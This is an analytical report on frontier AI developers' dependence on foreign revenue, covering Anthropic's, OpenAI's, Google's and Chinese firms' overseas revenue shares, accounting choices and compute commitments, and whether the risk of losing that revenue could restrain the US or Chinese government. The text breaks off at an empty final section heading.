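# Dependence of frontier AI developers on foreign customers and overseas revenue

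## What dependence on foreign customers means, and how it could restrain a state

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples, and China has several of its own. These companies sell around the world, but each answers chiefly to the government of its home state, which can legally decide whom the company may serve. In practice two home states matter, the United States and China. Together they hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind frontier AI, and their developers produced all fifty of the highest-ranked models, according to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. Almost every other country gets its frontier AI from foreign companies, over the internet.

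AI developers and their foreign customers depend on each other. If Washington forbids the sale of an American model to a Brazilian bank that uses it for customer service, the bank loses that service and the developer loses the bank's payments. If such payments are large in total and hard to replace, a home state that acts against its companies' foreign customers also damages its own AI industry, and the prospect of that damage might restrain it.

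### What frontier developers sell, and why they need so much computing power

Developers sell their models in several overlapping ways. Individuals and office teams pay a monthly subscription for a chat application or a coding tool. Businesses pay according to use when their own software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, resell the models to their own customers. Some developers also show advertisements to users of a free version. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a survey by a research group that tracks the industry, also lists licensing fees and services for enterprises and governments.

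The revenue mix differs considerably between companies. OpenAI has a free tier supported by advertising, along with subscriptions and usage-based sales, and reaches more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses, according to its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells no advertising. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that much of this revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. These customers can leave quickly if they have an alternative supplier.

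Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three big cloud companies' marketplaces, according to the company's prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as an expense (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). A dollar of foreign sales made this way therefore leaves Anthropic less than a dollar to spend on anything else.

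A frontier developer's largest expense is computing power, or compute, supplied by data centres full of specialised chips. Developers use some of it to run finished models for customers, which is called inference, and some for research and training. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference. At the three companies Epoch AI compared, the final training runs that produce finished models accounted for only a small share of research compute. Developers also have to run expensive experiments to find out which of many plausible research directions work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $8.95 billion, a little over half of its operating expenses.

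OpenAI's own account of its growth, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and revenue funds the next round of compute. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this parallel growth as a sign that compute limits how many customers OpenAI can serve, which is plausible. But it does not show that customers paid for the compute, because the figures would look much the same if investors had paid first and revenue had followed.

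Developers also have to reserve computing capacity years ahead. They do this through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease future capacity that require them to pay all or part of the price even if their sales fall. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.96 billion. Renting capacity at short notice instead costs significantly more, and Anthropic named $5.0 billion of short-term compute as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

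OpenAI's sales do not cover its costs either. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the same period while its losses widened. Outside capital fills such gaps, so the claim that customers, foreign or domestic, pay for compute needs its own evidence.

### The claim as a chain of four links

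The claim that foreign revenue restrains a home state combines four separate claims:

1. A large share of the developer's revenue comes from customers outside its home state. This is the foreign revenue share, written *s*.
2. That revenue pays for computing power which the developer could not easily finance in another way.
3. Foreign customers would leave, or would lose access, if the home state acted against their countries.
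4. The home state's government would care enough about the resulting loss to hold back.

All four must be true together for foreign customers to restrain a state. A developer might earn half its revenue abroad but have investors willing to replace all of it. Customers might resent the home state's conduct but keep paying because no other model is as good. A government might foresee the full loss and decide that its security aims are worth it. Because the conditions also involve customers' options and a political decision, as well as a company's accounts, a high value of *s* alone shows little about whether the state would be restrained.

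Here, restraint means that a government refrains from an act it would otherwise choose, because of the consequences for itself. Governments usually refrain from hostile acts because they have no wish to commit them, so the fact that a home state has not acted against its foreign customers is weak evidence of restraint. A case in which officials wanted to act but decided against it because of the lost sales would be better evidence.

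Interest in such a restraint comes mainly from states that have no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls such a jurisdiction an "AI middle-power" if its market, regional influence or regulation still gives it some hold over how developers deploy their models. A leading AI power can promise states without a frontier developer that it will keep supplying them and will not abuse its lead, but they have no court in which to enforce the promise. If the leading power would lose something it could not replace by breaking the promise, they would have some assurance that did not rest on goodwill. A large market such as the European Union could threaten a noticeable loss alone, while a small country would have to hope that bigger buyers took its side.

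### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The size of a trade relation is a poor guide to how much either party needs it. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes between sensitivity and vulnerability, and most later writers use this distinction. Sensitivity is how much a party loses when a relation is cut, before it can adjust. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after adjusting as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but if one has untapped oil fields at home, it is much less vulnerable.

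The same reasoning applies to a developer's sales. Suppose two developers each earn $100 billion a year, 40% of it abroad, and their home state then bars all foreign sales. Developer A has domestic customers waiting because it lacked the compute to serve them, and within two years it sells them $30 billion a year of the capacity that foreigners used. Developer B has no customers waiting and finds only $5 billion a year of new sales.

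| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue before the ban | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Foreign sales lost at once (sensitivity) | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Sales replaced after adjustment | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Annual loss that remains (vulnerability) | $10 billion | $35 billion |

If *R* is annual revenue and *r* is the fraction of lost sales that the developer eventually replaces, then sensitivity is *sR* and vulnerability is *sR*(1 − *r*). The two developers have the same *s*, but B's lasting loss is three and a half times A's. The example leaves out the cost of serving the lost customers. A developer would lose less if it no longer had to pay that cost, but one with large compute commitments may have to keep paying for the capacity.

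Only vulnerability gives lasting restraint. A government considering a ban that would affect developer A knows that three-quarters of the loss will be gone in two years. It can lend the company money until then, or line up domestic buyers before announcing the ban. High sensitivity may lead it to delay the ban, but only until these preparations are complete. With developer B, the government faces roughly the same loss every year for as long as the ban lasts.

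Even a short loss can do permanent damage if the company does not survive it intact. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns investors that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults across its other agreements and put essential resources at risk. If a sudden fall in foreign sales caused such defaults, and no rescue came in time, much of the harm would outlast the adjustment and count as vulnerability. Heavy fixed commitments make this more likely, while large cash reserves make it less likely.

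The developer's vulnerability also differs from the government's. A $35 billion loss to one company matters to a government only if it affects something the government values, such as tax receipts, a rising stock market or a lead over a rival state. A government that regards its developers as central to national power may care more about the loss than the shareholders do, but it may care little if it expects a domestic competitor to take over the developer's role.

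### Cutting foreigners off, and coercing them

A home state might be restrained from two quite different acts, and foreign revenue may bear on them differently.

A state could cut foreigners off from its AI, usually through an export control, a legal rule that requires a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to foreign persons. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the US government cut off foreign access to some of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that companies using those models through the major cloud platforms all lost access at the same time. Such a cutoff destroys the revenue directly, whether or not the customers would have chosen to leave, and officials can estimate much of the cost beforehand. The relevant figure, however, is the revenue from the countries that the government targets. If *s* is 40% but the target accounts for 1% of sales, the direct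 cost of cutting it off is that 1%. The cost rises only if customers in other countries conclude that they could be next and begin to move.

The home state could also use its lead in AI to coerce other countries, for example by threatening to cut off access unless they make trade concessions, or by exploiting a military or cyber advantage from its models. Such coercion doesn't automatically reduce foreign revenue, because customers have to decide to leave. That is hardest when they have no good substitute, which is also when a threat to withhold the models is most frightening. If the threatened country gives in, its companies keep paying as before.

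Most scholarship on trade and power concerns this danger. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade toward smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, explains how Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the argument for global networks in 2019. In their account, a state with legal authority over a network's central nodes can deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). A developer that serves half the world's businesses from data centres under its home state's jurisdiction looks much like such a node.

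Each additional foreign customer adds to what the home state could lose and to what it could threaten. Which effect is larger depends on whether the developer can replace its customers sooner than they can replace it. Keohane and Nye held that power in such relationships comes from asymmetric dependence, which favors the less dependent side. Foreign revenue can still make a threat to cut off access less credible if losing that revenue would be ruinous. It offers less protection against military or cyber coercion, because a state can use its models for those purposes without disrupting commercial contracts. Foreign customers could respond only with a boycott, which would also do them some harm.

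### Buyers, suppliers and investors

Frontier developers depend on foreign suppliers as well as foreign customers. The United States relies heavily on Asian companies for chip fabrication, memory and packaging, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls "asymmetric interdependence". China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union on American cloud providers, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), which applies Keohane and Nye's theory to national AI strategies.

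Dependence on suppliers differs from dependence on buyers. When a buyer leaves, the developer loses money, which can come instead from other customers, lenders or the state. When a chip manufacturer stops deliveries, the developer may be unable to replace the chips for years, however much it spends. Taiwan's importance to American AI as a chip supplier is therefore not evidence that foreign customers have leverage over Washington, since their leverage could be negligible even if the supplier's is very strong.

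Foreign investors are in a weaker position than either, at least in the short run. A customer who pays by the month or by the request can withhold each new payment, while a sovereign wealth fund that has bought newly issued shares has already handed over its money. The fund can sell the shares or decline to join the next funding round, but it cannot ordinarily demand a refund. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as Rijo reports, and a company with reserves that large can wait some time for new backers.

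One party can hold several of these positions at once. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with compute, resell its models and own part of the company. Both are American, but a foreign country could combine similar positions if its businesses bought access, its factories made memory chips and its state fund held shares. If a home state backed down in a dispute with such a country, analysts would need to take care in establishing whether lost sales contributed to the decision.

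## How much frontier developers earn abroad

Anthropic earns a little under a third of its revenue outside the United States. It is the only large American developer that sells little besides AI models and has a published foreign revenue share. OpenAI has not published a split by country. Google, Microsoft and Meta earn about half or more of their revenue abroad, but most of that foreign revenue comes from advertising, office software and general cloud services. The Chinese developers with published figures are far smaller, and their foreign shares vary widely.

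### Anthropic's sales at home and abroad

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the prospectus. Rijo puts total revenue that year at $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid roughly $1.5 billion.

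Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, extended the company's accounts to the end of September. Eastmoney's *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), drawing on the company's filings, reports that Anthropic earned $23.470 billion in the United States and $9.772 billion in other countries in the first nine months of 2026. The foreign share was therefore 29.4%, a few percentage points lower than in 2025.

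Anthropic's foreign revenue in nine months of 2026 was more than six times that of all of 2025, but its foreign share fell slightly because American revenue grew between seven and eight times. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more money abroad, even though foreign sales made up a smaller share of its revenue.

Growth this fast also makes annual figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic earned two and a half times as much revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but that quarter still supplied about half of the nine-month total. The 29.4% figure therefore mostly describes the company from April onwards.

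*Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If the foreign share stayed at 29.4%, customers outside the United States were by then paying at a rate of about $23.5 billion a year. That is roughly how much annual revenue Anthropic would lose if all its foreign sales stopped at once. The figure could be wrong by several billion dollars because it combines an estimate of recent sales with a share from a slightly earlier period.

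Revenue figures split only into American and international do not show which countries matter most. If one country supplied a tenth of Anthropic's foreign revenue, it would account for about 3% of the company's total revenue, and its government alone would have little leverage.

Some individual customers are larger than that. Two of them generated nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Revenue was somewhat less concentrated in the first nine months of 2026, when Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% but the five largest together provided about 25%. That is roughly $8.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic earned outside the United States. Anthropic's management may have more reason to worry about losing a few large customers than about any foreign country.

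### Why most of ChatGPT's users are abroad but much of the money may not be

The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimates that nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada, according to the technology news outlet The Information. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users at the time. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, citing a leaked audited statement. Multiplying that revenue by the share of users abroad would give nearly $12 billion in foreign revenue, which is almost certainly far too high.

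Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and the proportion who pay tends to be higher in rich countries. Prices also vary by country. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in 2025, it charged 399 rupees a month, less than $5, while its standard subscription in the United States cost $20. Advertisers also pay more to reach people who have more to spend, which is why The Information treats the location of ChatGPT's users as a problem for OpenAI's plans to build a large advertising business.

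A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. Let *u* be the share of users who are abroad, and let *k* be the average revenue from a domestic user divided by the average revenue from a foreign one. The foreign revenue share is then

*s* = *u* / (*u* + *k*(1 − *u*)).

If domestic and foreign users bring in the same amount per user on average, *k* is 1 and the two shares are equal. The table sets *u* at 90%, the figure for ChatGPT, and counts Canada as domestic because the user estimate does.

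| Revenue per user in the US and Canada, as a multiple of revenue per user elsewhere (*k*) | Share of revenue from elsewhere (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 31% |

Facebook's figures suggest how much more a business that depends on advertising earns from a user in the United States or Canada than from one elsewhere. In the last quarter of 2023, about 91% of Facebook's monthly users were outside those two countries, almost the same proportion as ChatGPT's. Its parent company, Meta, reported average quarterly revenue of $68.44 per user in the two countries and $13.12 worldwide. A user there therefore brought in about nine times as much as a user elsewhere, and the 91% of users elsewhere supplied only a little over half of the revenue.

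Appfigures, a company that tracks mobile apps, estimated in August 2025 that the United States accounted for about 10% of downloads of the ChatGPT app but 38% of spending in it. That is around five times as much spending per download as in the rest of the world. The estimate excludes people who subscribe through the website, and it predates much of OpenAI's advertising.

If *k* is between 5 and 10, the foreign share of ChatGPT's consumer revenue is between 47% and 64%. OpenAI's consumer business would then depend more on foreign customers than Anthropic does overall. But OpenAI also sells subscriptions and API access to businesses, and ChatGPT user numbers give little indication of where those businesses are. A credible estimate of the whole company's foreign share would need data on both consumer and business customers.

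Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between foreign use and foreign revenue. In 2025, 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, according to AllMind AI, a market analysis site. Foreign customers supplied only about a third of Anthropic's revenue that year. Anthropic said that use per person in South Korea, Australia and Singapore was outpacing that in the United States, Malay Mail (2025) reported. The company was also planning more than 100 new jobs in Dublin, London and Zurich.

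This is largely because consumers bring Anthropic relatively little money. Subscriptions, including those that businesses buy, made up less than 20% of its 2025 revenue, according to Eastmoney. Even if foreigners had paid for 80% of those subscriptions, they would have contributed less than 16 percentage points to the foreign share of revenue. The rest of that share had to come from customers who pay according to use, mostly businesses. Sacra reports that in the twelve months to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%.

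User counts can therefore mislead a government about how much its citizens matter to a developer. A country with 100 million free users may bring the developer less income than one with a few hundred large companies that run Claude all day. Free users could still become valuable if advertising improves or more of them subscribe, and a developer may take that into account.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

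Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350.0 billion in 2024, 49% of it from the United States, according to its annual report. Europe, the Middle East and Africa supplied 29%, Asia and the Pacific 16%, and the rest of the Americas 6%. Microsoft reported revenue of $281.7 billion for the year to June 2025, of which $137.2 billion, or 49%, came from outside the United States. No single foreign country supplied more than 10%. Meta had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024, 62% of it from outside the United States and Canada.

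These figures cover each company's whole business. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising beside search results and videos, and almost all of Meta's comes from advertising on its social networks. Microsoft sells Windows, office software and cloud computing. None of the figures separates out what foreign customers pay for AI models, so the foreign share of AI revenue could be higher or lower than the foreign share of total revenue.

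The whole-company figures still help show how much revenue foreign governments could target if they retaliated against US restrictions. If Washington barred foreigners from using Google's Gemini models, Google would lose its Gemini revenue abroad but could keep selling search advertising there. If foreign governments retaliated, they could also tax or restrict Google's other services. Google and Microsoft therefore have more foreign revenue at risk in a broad dispute than their sales of AI models would suggest, while Anthropic has hardly any other business for a foreign government to target.

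xAI, the developer of the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access around the world. A foreign share for SpaceX as a whole would reflect those businesses too, so it cannot stand in for xAI's own share.

xAI also illustrates how a domestic sale can depend on foreign customers indirectly. Anthropic has agreements with xAI that could lead it to spend as much as $84.5 billion on computing capacity through 2029, Almazora reports, and it can cancel most of this with 90 days' notice. Its payments count as American revenue for xAI. But if Anthropic lost its foreign customers and needed less capacity, it could cut this spending quickly, and xAI would lose revenue without having lost a foreign customer of its own.

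### Chinese developers

For a Chinese developer, foreign revenue means revenue from outside mainland China. Two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses describe almost opposite businesses.

MiniMax earned about 73% of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025. It sells mainly to consumers, through products such as Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and Hailuo, a video generator. Singapore and the United States were its largest foreign markets, each accounting for more than a fifth of its total revenue. Zhipu, by contrast, earned most of its money in mainland China in the first half of 2025. About 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own computer systems, a service that Chinese companies and public bodies often prefer because it keeps their data in-house.

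Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seems closer to MiniMax in its share of revenue from abroad. In early 2026, Chinese media reported that its overseas revenue had exceeded its domestic revenue for the first time. Those reports were not based on audited accounts, and a brief surge of interest in a new model could have produced the result.

MiniMax's total revenue in those nine months was about $53 million, of which roughly $39 million came from abroad. Anthropic's foreign sales in the first nine months of 2026 were about 250 times as large, although its foreign share of revenue was less than half of MiniMax's. Losing its foreign customers might have ruined MiniMax, but it would hardly have affected the Chinese government's tax receipts.

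Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission, make the Chinese figures even harder to interpret. American companies such as Fireworks run Moonshot's Kimi K3 for their own customers on US machines, and the coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Moonshot earns money from such use only if a licence or a separate agreement requires payment. Its models could therefore be widely used abroad while its foreign revenue stayed modest.

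The table sets the available figures side by side. The periods and definitions differ, so small differences between the shares mean little.

| Developer | Period | Foreign revenue share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 33% | Revenue outside the US; total $4.6 billion | Eastmoney, on the prospectus |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | 29.4% | Revenue outside the US; total $33.2 billion | Eastmoney, on the filing |
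| OpenAI | 2025 | Not published | Total revenue $13.1 billion | capefearadvisors, on a leaked statement |
| Google (Alphabet) | 2024 | 51% | Whole company, outside the US; total $350.0 billion | Annual report |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 49% | Whole company, outside the US; total $281.7 billion | Annual report |
| Meta | 2024 | 62% | Whole company, outside the US and Canada; total $164.5 billion | Annual report |
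| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | About 73% | Revenue outside mainland China; total about $53 million | Hong Kong prospectus |
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | Less than half | Revenue outside mainland China; total about 191 million yuan | Hong Kong prospectus |
| Moonshot | Early 2026 | More than half | Revenue outside mainland China; unaudited | Chinese press reports |

### The address on the bill

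Companies usually assign revenue to countries by the customer's address, which can be far from where people use the product. For example, Meta attributed $18.35 billion of its 2024 revenue, about 11%, to customers in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram. The money came largely from Chinese retailers and games companies advertising to people elsewhere.

Large companies that buy centrally cause a similar problem for AI developers. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees worldwide, according to Sacra. If a firm like this paid for everyone through its American branch, all of the revenue would count as American, and if it paid through an Irish subsidiary, all of it would count as foreign, regardless of where employees used the product. Microsoft says in its accounts that its American total includes sales to some multinational organisations because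 it is impracticable to work out where that revenue originates.

Anthropic's five biggest customers each provide about 5% of its revenue on average. If one of them moved its contract from California to Dublin, Anthropic's published foreign share of revenue could rise by about five percentage points without any change in who used Claude.

Singapore accounts for almost a quarter of MiniMax's revenue, which is probably more than its roughly six million residents generate. This may be because many international companies have their regional headquarters there, and sales through those offices can be recorded as Singaporean even when the final users live elsewhere.

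A developer's foreign revenue can also leave out foreign use of its model through other companies' software. Microsoft, for example, has integrated Claude into its Copilot assistant, according to AllMind AI. When an office in Germany buys Copilot, it pays Microsoft, and Microsoft, an American company, pays Anthropic for Claude. The office's use of Claude may therefore not appear in Anthropic's foreign revenue, but Anthropic would still lose that business if the US government prohibited Germans from using Claude by any route.

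Some customers also hide their location. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a user there may have to go through an intermediary in another country. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That estimate covers all violations, and customers who hide their location probably account for only part of it.

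These distortions more likely make Anthropic's published foreign share too low than too high, because many of the intermediaries between it and foreign users are American, including software companies that embed Claude. But American companies that pay through foreign subsidiaries raise the figure, and it cannot be corrected reliably from the public accounts.

### Sales through cloud companies

About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, which is called gross accounting. A developer can do this if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. If the developer is only an agent, or the cloud company makes the sale, the developer records only the part it receives, which is called net accounting.

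OpenAI uses net accounting for certain sales through Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says that two companies with the same business model can reach different accounting conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the regulator. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of model use through a cloud partner, OpenAI records about 20 cents and Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group.

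The effect is smaller across Anthropic's whole business. Axios, citing a source familiar with the company's finances, reports that net accounting would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by about 6–10%. If roughly 47% of sales go through partners, this implies that the partners keep 13–21% of what those customers pay.

Gross and net accounting can also produce different foreign shares. Suppose customers pay $100 million for a developer's models, 47% of it through an American cloud company that keeps a fifth of each payment. The split between American and foreign customers in this example is invented.

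| $ million | American customers | Foreign customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Sales through the cloud company | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| All payments | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A developer that uses gross accounting and assigns each sale to the final customer's country reports $100 million in revenue, 30% of it foreign.

Now suppose the developer uses net accounting and treats the cloud company as its customer. It receives $37.6 million from the cloud company, four-fifths of $47 million, and records all of this as American revenue because the cloud company is American. Only the $10 million of direct foreign sales counts as foreign, which is 11% of the developer's total revenue of $90.6 million.

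| Accounting method | Total revenue | Foreign revenue | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, by final customer's country | $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| Net, by final customer's country | $90.6 million | $26 million | 29% |
| Net, with the cloud company as customer | $90.6 million | $10 million | 11% |

The middle row shows that subtracting the cloud company's cut hardly changes the foreign share. The share would not change at all if foreign and American customers made the same proportion of their purchases through the cloud company. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether sales are assigned to the cloud company's country or the customer's. Comparing two developers' foreign shares therefore requires knowing how each counts sales through resellers. If OpenAI ever publishes a foreign share, a figure well below Anthropic's could partly reflect how it counts sales through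 Microsoft.

None of these choices changes what would happen if the US government barred all foreign sales. The developer in the example would lose $26 million of income, whether its accounts had shown a foreign share of 30% or 11%. The cloud company would lose its $4 million cut. Both are American, so US companies would lose the full $30 million.

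## How foreign revenue pays for computing power

Customers outside the United States paid Anthropic $9.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in that period. A company pools its income, so this revenue cannot be matched to particular expenses. Anthropic also held more than $100 billion from investors, so it could have kept paying for compute and infrastructure for some time without foreign customers. Their importance depends on how much of each payment remains after expenses, and on whether investors would still cover the gap if foreign sales stopped.

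### From a customer's payment to a data centre

When a business pays to use Claude, part of the money covers the computing power that produced the answers. The rest can go to staff, to experiments and training runs for the next model, or into reserves.

In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, about 15% of its revenue (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Its total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). If the cost of serving customers was all compute, about $6.5 billion went to research, training and the company's own use of its models. The table scales these amounts to $100 of revenue.

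| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers | $15 |
| Compute for research, training and internal use | $40 |
| Staff, cloud companies' cuts and all other operating expenses | $49 |
| Operating loss | $4 |

When a customer pays Anthropic $100, about $85 remains after the cost of serving that customer, and nearly half of that $85 goes to other computing. Foreign sales help pay for new models mainly through this surplus.

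Anthropic's cash grew despite its operating loss. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, while it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Some of its expenses, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash. The $3.93 billion in operating cash flow is therefore a better starting point than the operating loss for assessing how losing foreign sales would affect the company.

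Anthropic's net loss is a much worse guide. It reached $104 billion over nine months, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), mostly because of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense even though the company pays nobody.

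Customers have also paid for more of Anthropic's past spending than investors have. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it published its accounts to June. It had therefore used a net total of about $10 billion of investors' money, while its revenue since the start of 2025 came to almost $21 billion.

Compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in the third quarter. The quarter's compute and infrastructure expense was about $9.9 billion, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. More than half of that, $5.0 billion, went to expensive short-term capacity, which pushed the company into an operating loss. If the 29.4% foreign share for the first nine months also held in that quarter, foreign customers paid about $5.0 billion, roughly what the short-term capacity cost.

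### How OpenAI and Google pay instead

OpenAI relies much more on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its losses widened. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), an anonymous reference site. The amount raised was more than nine times its 2025 revenue. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, contrasted Anthropic with an "unfocused and money-burning competitor" and mentioned reports that OpenAI had delayed its stock market listing until 2027.

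A company that already loses money has to raise another dollar for each dollar of foreign revenue it loses, unless it can cut its costs. OpenAI has not published the foreign share of its revenue, but if it were half, losing all foreign sales would cost the company $20 billion a year at its current size. Another funding round as large as the one in March would cover six years of that lost revenue, but OpenAI would also need the money to cover its existing losses.

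Google can pay for AI from search advertising, cloud computing and its other businesses. 财经网 reports that Google took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven and a half times as much as Anthropic. If about half of this came from abroad, as in 2024, foreign customers paid Google around $65 billion that quarter. Their money helps pay for the chips that train Gemini, though many of these customers were advertisers who may never have used a Gemini model.

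Google would still receive most of that money after a ban on foreign use of Gemini. But it does not pay for everything from income. In June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Of these three companies, Anthropic is the best test of whether foreign customers pay for compute, because it has no large older business to draw on and its customers bring in enough cash that losing them would change the result.

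### Long contracts for compute, short ones with customers

*Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Leases with Google and the chip company Broadcom account for nearly a third of its commitments, and its deals with Amazon and Oracle are each worth more than $100 billion.

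Anthropic raised its stated total slightly in November, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. The revised schedule appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

| When the payments fall | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
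| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The average is lower after 2030 because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts for those years, so it does not mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute then.

Some of the commitments are take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total, just under a quarter, was for arrangements that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion that the company expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price. Tully examined seven large infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value.

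In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business that it had yet to deliver, Kahn reports. That is less than a sixth of what it must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about the mismatch: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

To reduce the risk, Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make it costly for foreign customers to leave by choice, but they would probably give Anthropic little protection if the US government banned the sales, because a supplier that cannot legally deliver a service usually cannot demand payment for it.

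Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to guard against weak demand by planning its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, according to EconoTimes. If sales exceed that scenario, the company has a cushion that could also absorb some loss of foreign revenue, though the cushion would be much smaller if a ban came when growth at home was already weak.

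### The funding lost when foreign sales stop

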